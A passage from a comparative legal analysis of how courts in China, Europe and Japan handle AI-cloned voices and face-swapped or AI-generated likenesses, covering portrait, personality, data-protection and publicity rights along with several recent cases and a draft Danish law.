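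Judges can also compare the voices by ear. Shanghai Observer's *当AI“说”出你的声音，该怎么证明被侵权了？* (2026) describes a meeting in August 2025 at which more than a dozen judges and assistants debated whether that was enough. They could hear the similarity. Some thought the court could compare voices as it compares portraits, while others objected that a skilled voice actor can imitate many voices, so listening alone cannot rule out another source. Another weakness is that a judge who hears two samples side by side, knowing what the claimant alleges, only has to decide whether they sound alike, which is easier than recognising a voice unprompted.

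More than two-thirds of the meeting favoured an expert comparison, even though Wang would have to pay for it in advance and travel to Shanghai. The experts had no access to the training material, so they compared the synthetic audio with a new recording of Wang. They measured 28 features of the formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that shape timbre, and found that 24 differed by less than 10 per cent. They did not say whether the AI voice came from her.

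Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many other women would match the synthetic voice equally well. Results can also differ widely, as the rival reports in Chengdu did. Interviewed about the *Genshin Impact* case in *米哈游诉AI变声软件判赔75万元* (Wu, 2026), the lawyer Li Zhenwu thought that voiceprint comparisons between humans and AI could probably serve only as a reference for the judge. Even a perfect comparison would measure only how similar the voices are, not whether anyone who hears the clone thinks of the speaker.

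User comments can show that. If listeners had written the audiobook narrator's name under the stranger's recording before she complained, they would have recognised her without prompting, and many of them would be strangers to her. A court would need to check that the title had not revealed her name and that the comments came from real listeners. A lack of comments proves little, particularly for a clip as short as a prize announcement. A speaker known mainly within a trade could ask casting directors to pick her clone out of several synthetic voices without telling them whom to expect. Their answers would suit the *Yin* test better than another voiceprint report.

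Wang also had to show that the company had used her voice. The trial court borrowed a rule from copyright law, under which a claimant must show that the defendant could have had access to her work and that the two works are substantially similar. Wang's recordings were publicly available online, and the expert figures supported a finding of similarity. The company then had to explain where its voice came from, and it could not. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling and the award of 50,000 yuan. According to Kankan News's *配音员声音被AI“偷”走，上海首例AI合成声音侵权案终审宣判* (2026), the appeal court found the voices similar enough for ordinary people to connect the company's voice with Wang.

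That wording resembles the Chengdu test, yet Wang won even though the court noted her low public profile. The two courts seem to have meant different things by it. The Chengdu court required the public to know the actor's voice already, while the Shanghai court apparently required only that ordinary people would link the two voices if they heard both. The Shanghai reading protects far more speakers, but it makes it hard to distinguish recognizing a person's voice from finding two voices similar.

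The appeal judge, Wu Dan, denied that the court had reversed the burden of proof. Wang still had to prove her case with the evidence she could obtain, and the company's silence counted against it only after she had done so. Under this approach, the Chengdu actor might well have got an answer about the data behind "Meng Shuai". A developer can defeat such a claim with records showing that its AI voice came from someone else, but without records it may lose even when the resemblance is a coincidence.

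## How have Chinese courts decided face-swap cases?

Chinese courts protect the person whose face is added to someone else's footage mainly through the portrait right. The person in the original footage may no longer be visible in the finished video, and the Beijing Internet Court has held that she must then rely on personal information law.

### Peng: a face on offer

A company in Chongqing ran an app that let paying members generate images with another person's face. It had put Peng's portrait into the app without asking him. According to WIPO's summary, Peng sued for an apology and more than 50,000 yuan. On 19 May 2023, the Chongqing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court held in a final judgment that the company had infringed his portrait right by using photos and videos of him for profit. It ordered the company to apologize and pay 3,000 yuan.

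Recognisability was easy to establish because the app offered Peng's own face. It made little difference that members carried out the swaps, since the company had supplied the portrait and charged for its use. The ruling is more useful for cases where an operator argues that it is the wrong defendant because its app is no longer in the stores. A court can then check whether people can still get the app elsewhere, whether anyone still updates it, and who runs it and collects the fees. The Supreme People's Court published *Peng* as a typical case in June 2025, according to China Justice Observer (2025).

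### Liao and Wu: a video without its subject's face

Liao and Wu are models who post videos of themselves in ancient Chinese dress. Both found their videos used as templates in a face-swapping app, where users paid to put their own faces into the scenes. They sued separately in early 2023, and the Beijing Internet Court tried the claims together. The app's operator had replaced the models' faces in the templates with faces from other photographs.

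On 20 June 2024 the court rejected the portrait claims, although it found that the make-up, hairstyles, clothes, movements, lighting and camera cuts matched the models' videos. According to the Beijing Internet Court's collection of AI cases, a portrait centres on the face but can extend to a distinctive part of the body or a highly recognisable movement. Make-up, clothes and lighting are not part of it because they can be separated from the person. The public would take the woman in the template for someone else, and the operator had not defaced or forged the models' portraits.

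The claims over personal information succeeded. To make a template, the operator had to collect footage of the model's face and use software to blend the new face with some of the original features and expressions. The court treated these steps as processing her personal information, which required her consent. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, reports that the operator objected that another company had supplied the technology, but the court still held the operator responsible because the operator had decided how and to what extent the information was processed. The models had published the videos themselves, but with a clear notice that the videos were not licensed to paid software. *Face-swapping app fined for infringements* (Cao, 2024) puts the award at 3,500 yuan, including 1,000 for mental distress. The operator also had to stop and apologise.

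Removing the models' faces from the footage defeated the portrait claim but breached data law. The portrait right covers images that people can see, and the faces were gone by the time users saw the templates. Data law also covers what a company does with the footage beforehand, and the operator had to process the faces to remove them.

The templates also exploited the work that had gone into the costumes, make-up and filming. Judge Sun Mingxi told Global Times that the relevant rights holders could claim for this (*Beijing court rules 'face-swapping' app infringed on personal information*, 2024). A court in Shanghai's Jiading district allowed such a claim under copyright law. China Justice Observer reports that it ruled for Chen, who had filmed 13 short videos of historical costumes, against a small app that replaced only the faces in them.

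The Hangzhou Internet Court took a broader view of the portrait right on very similar facts. Liu and Jiang (2024), in *AI换脸行为刑法规制的纠偏*, report that the court upheld the claim of a person whose videos in traditional dress had become face-swap templates. The court reasoned that ordinary people could still tell whose body it was from the parts of the scene the app had left unchanged.

Article 1018 of the Civil Code allows this reading, since a portrait need not show a face. But viewers who recognise a scene may only be recognising a video. A follower of Liao might think "that is Liao's clip with another woman in it", which identifies the source of the template without mistaking anyone in it for Liao. The Beijing court's distinction avoids giving people a personality right in a costume or a lighting scheme. However, the court weakened its analysis by considering only what the general public would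 see. In *Yin*, two months earlier, the same court had also considered the views of the public in a relevant field, and followers who had watched Liao for years might recognise her by the way she moves.

### The actress: two scenes in a short drama

On 23 March 2026 the Beijing Internet Court disclosed a case in which the claimant's face had been added to someone else's footage. Legal Daily's *AI “盗脸”，不能只靠事后追责* (2026) names her as the actress Dilraba. Two segments of a 44-episode drama showed a character with her likeness, and viewers discussed online whether she had taken part. She sued the drama's producer and the company that streamed it.

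*Face-off over AI dramas' illegal use of personality rights* (Cao, 2026) reports that the producer called the resemblance a coincidence and "statistically probable", and said it had used prompts such as "pretty journalist" without referring to her. The trade column *下架4万部，撞脸明星的AI短剧攻防战* (市象, 2026) gives more detail, although it places the case in Hangzhou. A language model wrote the prompt in English, an image model generated a batch of faces, and the team chose one to put on the performer in the drama. When the court asked for a demonstration, the producer could not reproduce the process.

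Judge Zhao Qi rejected the defence. She explained that a slightly altered face still infringes if the public can recognise the person and that person has not agreed. According to *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* (Cao, 2026), she relied on the strong resemblance and on public comments from viewers who had identified the character as the actress unprompted. The streaming company had a licence to distribute the drama, but the licence did not cover the actress's portrait right, and the company had failed to review the content. The court ordered both companies to apologise on their video platforms and compensate the actress.

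The coincidence defence was weak even on the producer's own account. The model might have generated the face by chance, but the team then picked it from the batch, and people who make dramas for a living would probably notice that it was a star's face.

The legal question would be harder if the resemblance really were a coincidence. Judge Zhao reads the Code as making infringement depend on whom the public recognizes, so the producer's innocence should affect only fault, and therefore damages. The 2026 Opinion is narrower, because its likeness rule applies only if someone has used AI to process the person's name, portrait or similar attributes. The lawyer Wu Xiaolin, quoted in *China’s top court sets rules for AI deepfakes* (Chen, 2026), sums up the new standard as "identifiable equals infringement", but that leaves out this condition. If a model produced an actress's face without anyone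 giving it her pictures, she would have to rely on the Code. She could also argue that the developer processed her portrait when it trained the model, but that would not obviously make the producer responsible.

There is less reason to tolerate a coincidental resemblance here than in the Chengdu voice case, at least if the public recognises the claimant. A human double has an interest in using her own face, but an AI character does not, and its producer can pay to give it a different one.

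### How plausible is coincidence?

The defence matters most for microdramas, serials with episodes of a few minutes. Cao reports that AI has cut the cost of an episode from 50,000 yuan to 5,000. In late March 2026 several bloggers and models complained about the microdrama *Peach Blossom Hairpin*, which had more than 40 million views on the platform Hongguo. Baicai, who posts pictures of herself in traditional dress, said that a greedy and lecherous character had her clothes, jewellery and make-up. The model Qihai found that a villain who beat women and abused animals had a face very like hers.

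On 3 April Hongguo announced that it had removed the series and suspended uploads for 15 days, because the creator could not sufficiently prove that it had followed the rules on facial images. The Star's *Outcry in China over AI images in drama series* notes that the producer had not confirmed whether it used the bloggers' photos as templates. Baicai sued and settled before the hearing. Another model, Ma, and her photographer settled a separate dispute over a fantasy drama with more than 23 million views.

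Well-known actors had similar complaints. Yi Yangqianxi's agency said that several dramas on Hongguo had used his face without permission. *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse* (Li, 2026) reports that Zhao sued Hongguo's operator and its parent company, Douyin. A Beijing court heard the case in November. By October Hongguo had blocked, removed or corrected 43,992 works that it suspected of portrait infringement, according to Zhejiang Daily's *AI短剧“盗脸”病，及早治* (2026). No court had ruled on most of them.

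Some resemblances are probably accidental. An expert quoted in Beijing Daily's *AI短剧何以“一张脸演百剧”？* (2026) explains that training data are skewed towards regular, attractive faces and that producers then select the most conventional results, so characters drift towards an "aesthetic average". *China's short-drama platform begins to curb AI's 'one-face-fits-all' problem* (Lu, 2026) reports that Hongguo has told creators to stop giving different characters nearly identical faces. Faces can also change during a video. When a character turns her head or a hand covers part of her face, the model may follow its reference picture less closely and fill the gap with someone else's features. One producer showed 市象 a clip in which the male lead briefly turned into the actor Xiao Zhan, although neither the prompt nor the reference picture had caused this.

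Other resemblances are deliberate. The head of an AI drama studio told Beijing Daily that producers need a fixed "visual anchor" to keep a character's face constant, and that the quickest source is a set of photographs of a real person from several angles. In Jimu News's *北漂女演员身陷AI融脸“罗生门”* (2026), an AI drama worker said that artists work celebrities' features into generated characters, then adjust the faces if the software rejects the picture as too close to a star. A court therefore has good reason to ask how a face was made, because the finished picture alone often won't show whether its maker copied someone.

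Qihai's dispute has since become harder to resolve. In June 2026 she found advertisements for other AI dramas with faces that had her proportions and even her mole but differed in some details. She suspects that the makers of *Peach Blossom Hairpin* fed a set of her pictures to an AI model, and that the main Chinese image generators can now reproduce her. She may be right, but other producers could equally have copied her published photos or the character in the drama. In her lawsuit, Hongguo's operator has argued that she was not well known enough for the platform to recognise her easily. Whether the platform should have noticed the likeness is a separate question from whether people who know Qihai would recognise her in the character. By late November the courts had not decided her case or Zhao Liying's.

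### Should the threshold depend on the interest?

Judges usually decide recognisability by weighing all the circumstances together. Ruan Shenyu, a legal scholar at Renmin University, objects that this "holistic assessment" leaves too much to the individual judge and ignores the different interests behind the portrait right. Ruan (2026), in *Determining Identifiability of Portraits in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a separate threshold for each:

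| Interest | Who must recognise the person | How clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | The person portrayed | She recognises herself |
| Identity | People who know her | They are confident that it can only be her |
| Property | The general public | They recognise her at once, without her picture beside the disputed image |

The proposal's main idea is sensible. A humiliating picture can hurt someone even if strangers do not recognise her. Someone who wants a licence fee is claiming that her face attracts customers, and it attracts few if the public cannot recognise it. A strict test for property claims would also stop people from demanding fees whenever an AI character with an average pretty face looks a little like them.

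Chinese courts accept recognition by a small group in some cases. When a man used AI to turn a woman's profile picture into a sexualised cartoon and posted it in their chat group, the Beijing Internet Court found it enough that the group's members could recognise her from the figure and the conversation. The ruling supports a lower threshold where dignity is at stake, though not one as low as Ruan's, under which the claimant only has to recognise herself. Ruan's threshold is difficult to reconcile with Article 1018 if recognition means recognition by others. It would also be hard to test, because a judge could not easily contradict a person who says she sees herself.

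The threshold for property seems too high for people like Qihai. A model earns her living from agencies and advertisers, who may know her face well even if the general public does not. If a producer uses her face to avoid hiring a model, she loses a fee whether or not viewers can name her. Applying Ruan's test would repeat the mistake of the Chengdu voice case, whereas the wording of *Yin* would let a court consider the market in which the claimant works.

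### A face blended from two people

The lawyer Xiao Sa told Beijing Daily that a blended face in a commercial drama infringes a person's rights if the public can still recognise that person from its features. Suppose a producer blends a famous actress's face with a dental nurse's for a microdrama, without either woman's consent. On that view, the actress wins if viewers name her in the comments, even if half of the face comes from the nurse. If viewers recognised two actresses in a blended face, both should be able to sue, since nothing in the Code limits a picture to one subject.

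Ruan's account divides the claims differently. The actress has a property claim if the public recognises her at once, but not if the swindler merely looks familiar. The nurse has no property claim, because the public does not know her. An identity claim is difficult for both women. The nurse's sister may see the nurse's eyes, but the jaw clearly belongs to somebody else, so she could hardly be confident that the character can only be the nurse. A mole or an unusual scar copied from the photographs might change that. For a dignity claim, each woman need only recognise herself, so both could object to appearing as a swindler. By blending faces, a producer could therefore avoid the nurse's identity claim but still be liable to her on dignity.

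But a third woman, whose photographs the producer never used, might also see herself in the swindler and be just as upset, and a test of self-recognition cannot distinguish her from the nurse. Courts could apply the lowest threshold only where the claimant can show that the producer used her picture. Park (2026) reports in *My face turned into raw material without consent* that a columnist for the Chinese news site The Paper goes further and wants courts to look beyond recognisability, trace the source material and ask whether the production process was lawful.

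Data law already offers a version of this. Blending two faces means collecting and analysing both, which is processing that requires each woman's consent under the reasoning of the June 2024 judgments. The actress and the nurse would each have a claim even if nobody could recognise either of them in the result, but the third woman would not. The nurse must still prove that her photographs went into the blend, and usually only the producer knows whether they did.

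An advertising actress named Feng has met this obstacle. In July 2026 she saw an AI drama whose heroine seemed to have her mouth, nose, ears and face shape. In one scene, loose strands of hair fell at the same angle as in a portrait she had posted two years earlier. She discovered that an employee of the production company was among her contacts on the messaging app WeChat, where she had shared her portraits. The company denied using her face and refused to show her how it had generated the character, saying that this was confidential and that the platform had checked the records and found no infringement. When Feng published her accusation, the company sued her for defamation in Chengdu, but it also gave the heroine a new face.

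The hair may be Feng's best evidence of copying, because few portraits have the same strands in the same place, while many women share a face shape. The hair does little to prove that Feng is recognisable, and viewers disagreed about whether the heroine looked like her. That disagreement would matter less in a data claim. If a court followed the Shanghai judges in Wang's voice case, Feng's evidence of access and similarity could be enough to require an explanation from the company, which says it has already given the records to the platform.

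## How do European countries and Japan protect a voice or face from imitation?

The European Union has no personality right of its own. Each member state decides whether people have a right in their voice or face, what infringes it and what the victim can recover. EU law helps only indirectly, through the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers recordings and photographs of identifiable people, and the AI Act, which requires labels on deepfakes. Each state also uses its own rules to decide which country's law applies to a cross-border case, because Rome II, the EU regulation on cross-border wrongs, excludes violations of privacy and personality rights. The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from the EU, guarantees respect for private life, which the European Court of Human Rights interprets as including some control over one's image. But the court hears complaints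 only against states, so a victim cannot sue the maker of a clone there.

Suppose the audiobook narrator lives in Munich, and the stranger sells his recording from Copenhagen to listeners in Paris and Milan. Her chances of winning a claim against him depend on which country's law applies, and especially on whether that law protects her only if the clone deceives someone.

### Germany: a statute for faces, a general right for voices

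Germany's statute on portraits dates from 1907 and followed a scandal in which two photographers got into the room where former chancellor Otto von Bismarck lay dead and took his picture. Under section 22, nobody may distribute or publicly display a person's portrait without consent. Section 23 makes exceptions, chiefly for pictures of public figures and events, but they do not apply where the subject has a legitimate interest in preventing distribution or display. The statute does not forbid making a portrait, so it does not cover a face swap that stays on its maker's laptop. The victim has to rely on the general personality right instead.

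A picture can count as a portrait of someone without being a photograph of them. In 1999, on the same day as its *Marlene Dietrich* judgment, the Federal Court of Justice also ruled on an advertisement in which another woman re-created a famous scene of Dietrich's from the film *The Blue Angel*. The court treated the picture as a portrait of Dietrich because viewers would see her in it. By the same reasoning, an AI-generated face should count as a portrait of the person viewers see in it.

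Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a manipulated photograph of a face in 2005. A business magazine had put the head of Ron Sommer, then chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, on another man's body and shown him sitting on a crumbling letter T. Readers could see that the montage was a joke about the company, but they couldn't see that the magazine had also stretched the head by about five per cent, which made Sommer's face look longer and heavier. The court held that a photograph suggests its subject really looks like that, so an undisclosed change to the face conveys a falsehood about him, which satire does not automatically excuse. The changes made in a good face swap are likewise ones that viewers cannot notice.

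The 1907 statute does not mention the voice, so German courts protect it through the general personality right. In 1989 the Hamburg appeal court stopped a radio advertisement in which a mimic imitated the comedian Heinz Erhardt, who had died ten years earlier. The Berlin Regional Court II (Landgericht Berlin II) applied the same right to an AI voice on 20 August 2025. The claimant was a dubbing actor, whom the press identified as Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis. A YouTuber had narrated two videos with a voice very like his. The videos mocked the government and promoted the YouTuber's online shop. Viewers wrote in the comments that they recognised the voice. The YouTuber argued that he had lawfully obtained a synthetic voice from an AI tool.

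The court saw no relevant difference between a human mimic and a machine. The public connected the voice with the actor, and some viewers could think he had agreed to its use in the videos. Freedom of expression did not justify the use, because the videos did not comment on the actor. The YouTuber could have made the same political points in his own voice, and the imitation served mainly to attract attention. The court awarded €4,000, or €2,000 for each video.

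That sum is a notional licence fee, the price the parties would reasonably have agreed on had the YouTuber asked. The claim rests on unjust enrichment, under which someone who uses what belongs to another must pay the usual price for it even if he was not at fault. In *Yin*, the dubbing platform paid nothing because it was not at fault. A German claimant can recover the fee even if he never wanted to sell a licence. The Federal Court of Justice confirmed this in 2006, in a dispute over a car-rental advertisement that used a photograph of the politician Oskar Lafontaine. Lafontaine still lost, because the advertisement was a joke about his resignation as finance minister.

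Under the Berlin reasoning, the narrator would not have to prove that the tool had processed her recordings, because a recognisable imitation infringes whatever its source. A court could base her fee on the market price of audiobook narration. A label such as "AI narration" would remove the suggestion that she took part, which was one of the reasons the actor won. She should still have a reasonable case, because a recognisable voice would still be used commercially. A court would struggle to fix a fee for someone who has never sold her voice. That person could still demand that the use stop, but she would be compensated for injured feelings only if the intrusion was serious.

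### France and Italy: offences of deception

In France, protection starts with Article 9 of the Civil Code, which Parliament added in 1970 and which gives everyone the right to respect for their private life. Under its second paragraph, judges can order any measures that will prevent or end an intrusion, using summary proceedings in urgent cases. French courts developed a right to one's image from this provision and have treated the voice similarly. In 1975 a Paris court upheld the actor Claude Piéplu's objection to an advertisement that imitated his voice, because listeners could mistake the imitator for him. In 1982, in a case about recordings of the soprano Maria Callas, a Paris court described the voice as a kind of "image in sound".

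The same 1970 law made it an offence to publish a montage of someone's words or image without consent. The offence was meant for spliced tapes and doctored photographs. In May 2024, Parliament extended the offence (Article 226-8 of the Criminal Code) to algorithm-generated visual or sound content that represents a person's image or words. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a fine of €15,000, or two years and €45,000 if the offender used an online service to reach the public.

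The article does not require any damage, and showing the content to a single third person is enough. But publishing the content is not an offence if it is obviously a montage or obviously generated, or if the publisher expressly says so. The stranger therefore risks prosecution if he sells his audiobook in France as an ordinary reading, but probably not if he prints "AI narration" on the cover. The narrator loses the same fee either way, but in the second case she would have to sue under civil law.

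Italy has a newer and harsher offence, Article 612-quater of the Criminal Code. Law 132 of 2025, the country's general statute on artificial intelligence, added the article and has been in force since 10 October 2025. The article punishes anyone who causes a person unjust harm by passing on, publishing or otherwise spreading, without that person's consent, images, videos or voices that AI has falsified or altered. The content must be capable of deceiving people about whether it is genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, but there are exceptions, for example if the victim is a public authority targeted because of its functions.

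Unlike the French rule, the Italian rule requires harm. A person whose fake appears in an investment fraud can meet this requirement. A flattering clone of an unknown person's voice might not be an offence, because it is unclear what unjust harm it does. The narrator's lost income may qualify, but again only if listeners could believe that she did the reading.

Both countries wrote these offences to protect the public's trust in recordings as much as the person recorded. That makes sense for criminal law, because prison is a severe punishment for making a clone that deceives nobody. Victims of openly artificial clones therefore have to rely on personality rights. In Italy, a victim can use Article 10 of the Civil Code, which lets a court stop the abuse of a person's image, and the portrait rules in the Copyright Act of 1941. Neither mentions the voice, so she would have to argue by analogy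 that they protect it.

### Denmark: an unfinished law

Of these countries, Denmark has attracted the most attention, for a law that it has not yet passed. Nine parties agreed on the plan on 26 June 2025, and Kulturministeriet, the Danish culture ministry, published the agreement. One version of the draft would have brought the law into force on 31 March 2026. The government moved this date to 1 July 2026 in the version it sent to the European Commission on 31 October 2025, recorded in Kulturministeriet's *Act amending the Copyright Act* (2025). The Commission gave its opinion on 3 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act* (2026). Denmark had still not passed the law by the end of July.

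A new culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill on 8 October 2026. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that she hopes it will take effect at the New Year. The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) noted that it still needed Parliament's approval. As of early December 2026, the new rights are not yet in force.

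Danes have some protection in the meantime. The notes to the October 2025 version of the ministry's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* list the existing rules. Two unwritten principles, which the Danish Supreme Court has applied, forbid commercial use of a person's picture without consent and allow compensation for some other publications. Marketing law covers businesses. Section 264e of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who improperly manipulates another person's appearance and discloses the result, with a fine or up to six months in prison. These rules leave a gap for realistic fakes that an individual shares without a commercial purpose or provable bad intent.

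The draft would fill it with two rights:

| | Performers and artists (section 65a) | Everyone (section 73a) |
|---|---|---|
| What needs consent | Publishing a realistic digital imitation of a performance | Publishing a realistic digital imitation of physical characteristics, such as appearance, voice or movements |
| Who can claim | Nationals and residents of the European Economic Area | Any natural person, including foreigners |
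| How long it lasts | Until 50 years after the year of death | Until 50 years after the year of death |
| Main exceptions | Parody, caricature and pastiche, plus many of the ordinary copyright exceptions | Satire, parody, social criticism and the like, plus some news reporting |
| Money | Payment and compensation under the Copyright Act | Compensation under general civil law |

Neither right requires the publisher to have acted with intent, and neither carries a criminal penalty. A court could order an imitation removed from the medium on which it appears. Both rights cover only publication, so people could still make a clone for private use. The October 2026 bill appears to keep at least the outline of this structure, since B.T. describes the same protection for all citizens, with an addition for artists' performances.

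The satire exception in section 73a does not cover misinformation that may seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, such as their life, health, reputation or property. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports a similar limit in the new bill. Stampe concedes that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it. Someone turned a photograph from her own profile into a video in which she appeared to speak, and she said that a note reading "satire" at the end did not make it less intrusive.

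Protection under the draft depends largely on whether an imitation is "realistic", which the ministry's notes define as likely to be confused with a genuine recording or picture of the person. An imitation with neon green skin and pink eyes would not qualify, but one with discreet fangs or elven ears might. A painted portrait is not realistic in this sense, however exact the likeness. An imitation of a voice alone can qualify if the voice is so characteristic that listeners would confuse the clone with the speaker.

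This test is stricter than recognisability. Everyone may recognise the politician in a green-skinned cartoon, but nobody would mistake it for a photograph. As in France, the publisher can also avoid liability by labelling the imitation, because according to the notes a clearly labelled imitation will not normally cause confusion. The narrator would therefore probably lose a section 73a claim against a stranger who labels his audiobook honestly.

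Section 65a looks more promising for her. The notes give the reading of a book as an example of a performance that nobody may digitally imitate without consent. She has never read this novel aloud, but the notes also cover that situation, because they describe imitations as likely to draw on many performances over a long period, not on a single recording. What counts as a performance is less clear. Danish law excludes a purely mechanical reading, though the ministry has accepted since 1995 that an apparently neutral one can involve enough interpretation to qualify. The label remains a difficulty, because here too "realistic" means likely to be confused with the real thing. That is odd, since one concern in the notes is AI songs that compete directly with musicians' own releases, and a song titled "AI cover" still competes with them.

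### Why copyright law?

Schirru, a commentator on the bill, calls copyright a "rather uncommon approach" to deepfakes. The ministry explains the choice partly as a matter of tidy drafting, since the two new rights are closely related and the Copyright Act already governs much of the material that people use to make imitations. The ministry's larger aim is to get fakes off the internet. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges platforms to deal with notices of illegal content, and the ministry describes the new rules as primarily a way to trigger that duty.

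The Digital Services Act treats content as illegal if it breaks any law of the EU or of a member state, so a ban in the Danish Criminal Code or in a separate statute would trigger the same duty as one in copyright law. The draft would help victims because its rule is simple. At present, a platform that receives a complaint under section 264e has to judge whether the manipulation was improper. Under the draft, the victim need only explain that the video looks real, shows her and lacks her consent. The satire exception makes the rule less simple, because a moderator must decide whether a clip is satire long before any court does.

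The draft extends the Danish rules that implement Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive to performers' rights under section 65a, but not to section 73a. Under that article, large sharing platforms must delete reported content and make best efforts to keep it from coming back. A singer could therefore ask a platform to block further uploads of a cloned song. But a schoolteacher whose face was cloned would apparently have to report each copy, though the teacher may need blocking just as much.

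The main objection is that copyright can be sold. A studio could make a young actor sign over her digital double in her first contract, and she would then need the studio's permission to object to imitations of her own face. The draft gives some reason for this concern, because it allows people to transfer the consent and the right to use an imitation by agreement, and it applies the Copyright Act's rules on transfer to section 65a. However, the ministry does not regard section 73a as copyright. It describes one of the new rights as a personal right, proposes to rename the statute the "Copyright etc. Act", and rules out collective licensing of people's characteristics because they are so closely linked to the personality.

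German and Italian experience suggests that the choice of statute matters less than it seems. The German law of 1907 is titled an act on copyright in works of visual art and photography, and Italy has kept its portrait rules in the Copyright Act since 1941. But Germans still cannot sell the right to their own picture outright. The danger lies in the clauses on transfer, which Parliament could limit without moving the new rights to another law.

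### Japan: the Tsuda ruling

Japan has no statute on the right of publicity, so the courts created the right themselves. The leading case concerns Pink Lady, a singing duo popular in the late 1970s. In 2007 a women's magazine ran an article on losing weight by copying the duo's dance routines and illustrated it with 14 old photographs of them. They had not consented, and they sued the publisher. On 2 February 2012 the Supreme Court of Japan held that a person's name and likeness symbolise her personality, so she has a right not to have others use them without good reason. If her name or likeness attracts customers, she also has a right to control that commercial power. The court called this the right of publicity and derived it from personality rights rather than property.

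The court kept the right narrow, because famous people have to accept that others will write about them. A use infringes only if its sole purpose is to exploit the power to attract customers. The court gave three examples: selling the likeness to be looked at for its own sake, as on a poster; putting it on goods to make them stand out; and using it to advertise. Pink Lady lost because their photographs illustrated the article on dieting and filled parts of three pages in a magazine of about 200.

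The judgment did not decide whether a voice is protected. Kenjiro Tsuda, an actor with a well-known deep voice, brought that question to the Tokyo District Court in November 2025, when he sued TikTok's operator to have an anonymous account's videos deleted because they seemed to use his voice. Tech Times UK's *Jujutsu Kaisen Star's Voice Allegedly Cloned for 188 TikTok Videos* (2026) reports that the account posted 188 videos about urban legends and conspiracy theories between July 2024 and September 2025. The videos averaged about 1.47 million views, and Tsuda's lawyers estimated the income at 500,000 to 750,000 yen a month.

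TikTok answered that the narrator had a "generic male voice" and that the uploader had trained the AI on a friend's voice. The circumstances made this hard to believe. According to KSL's *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, an Associated Press report, the account was called "Nanami", the name of Tsuda's best-known character in the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*, and viewers often remarked on the resemblance. The account's profile picture reportedly also looked like one of his characters.

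On 30 September 2026 the court ruled that the right of publicity can cover a voice, the first such decision in Japan. The presiding judge, Aya Takahashi, wrote that the voice is "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait". She considered it an infringement to use a voice without permission when the obvious intention is to exploit its commercial appeal. This is the *Pink Lady* test, and its focus on purpose helps a claimant who cannot find out what a model was trained on. Even if the friend existed, an uploader who chooses a friend with a similar voice and names the account after Tsuda's character is evidently trying to attract Tsuda's audience.

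Tsuda nevertheless lost his claim for deletion. The account and its videos were already gone, and iNews24's *日 '주술회전' 성우, 틱톡 상대로 "목소리도 지적재산권" 첫 판결 받았다* (2026) reports that the court found he no longer had a legal interest in an order to remove them. His lawyer, Takashi Hirano, said the ruling "ended up making both sides look victorious". In the Associated Press passages, Judge Takahashi seems to be describing these videos, but Tech Times UK reports that the court never decided whether they infringed Tsuda's right. The Tech Times UK version fits the outcome better, since a court that finds nothing left to delete does not need to decide on infringement.

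The district court's ruling does not bind other Japanese courts, but guidance issued in August 2026 by an advisory body to the Justice Ministry supports it. Under that guidance, the right of publicity covers actors' voices just as it covers their likenesses. A non-profit organisation's survey, cited by iNews24, found more than 40,000 social media posts that used voices without permission, with 335 million views in total.

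### A voice that draws no customers

In Japan, a voice can come under the right of publicity if it has the power to attract customers, according to KAI-YOU's *声優 津田健次郎の生成AI訴訟、東京地裁が棄却* (2026). This test protects Tsuda because people will watch a video about ghosts to hear him narrate it. It would not protect the lawyer's son whose cloned voice asked his father for bail money, because the son's voice does not attract customers and the caller was not using it to do so. Tsuda also relied on unfair competition law, but that would not help the son either, since it protects signs that are already known in trade.

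He would have to rely on the personality right that underlies the right of publicity. Under *Pink Lady*, everyone, famous or not, has a right against the unjustified use of their name and likeness, and if a voice symbolises the personality as a portrait does, it should have the same basic protection. The Supreme Court of Japan set out the test for portraits in 2005, in a case about a magazine that published a photograph and sketches of a criminal defendant in court. Judges weigh the person's position, what the picture shows, and the purpose, manner and necessity of the use, and decide whether the use goes beyond what people must tolerate in society. Using a clone to defraud the speaker's father surely does. But this argument extends the Tokyo ruling by analogy, because Tsuda is famous and the court did not have to decide what an unknown speaker can claim.

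The narrator falls between the two. Some listeners know her voice, but the stranger did not put her name on the recording, and he probably chose her because she reads well. He could argue that he wanted a competent narrator and not her customers, and that defence might succeed under a test of sole purpose. She could then argue that the use exceeded what she must tolerate, but that claim mainly compensates distress, and she has lost a fee. The Berlin court avoided this difficulty by asking what a licence would have cost.

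許 (2026), in *嗓音成TikTok搖錢樹！津田健次郎提告TikTok，日本首度認定AI盜聲侵犯肖像權*, points out that the complicated licensing of character voices also makes it hard for many Japanese voice actors to sue alone. Fans may know a voice only as that of a cartoon character, whose rights belong to a production company. If a clone attracts fans because it sounds like the character, the defendant can argue that the character attracted them, not the actor.

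## How does US law treat a cloned voice or face?

American victims of cloning rely mainly on the right of publicity, which is a matter of state law. According to a Congressional Research Service report that Rijo cites, one study found that 35 states recognised the right as of 2020, and 25 have a statute on it. New York recognises it only by statute. Sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law forbid using a living person's name, portrait, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. California has a statute against knowing uses in advertising or on products, and a broader right developed by its courts. A company that sells a clone nationwide may therefore be liable in one state and not in another.

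In most states, the claimant usually has to prove that the defendant used her identity without her consent for commercial advantage, and that this harmed her. With a clone, it is often difficult to prove that the defendant used her identity, because a computer-generated voice is not literally hers. American courts faced this problem long before AI, when advertisers hired people to imitate singers.

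### Human imitators

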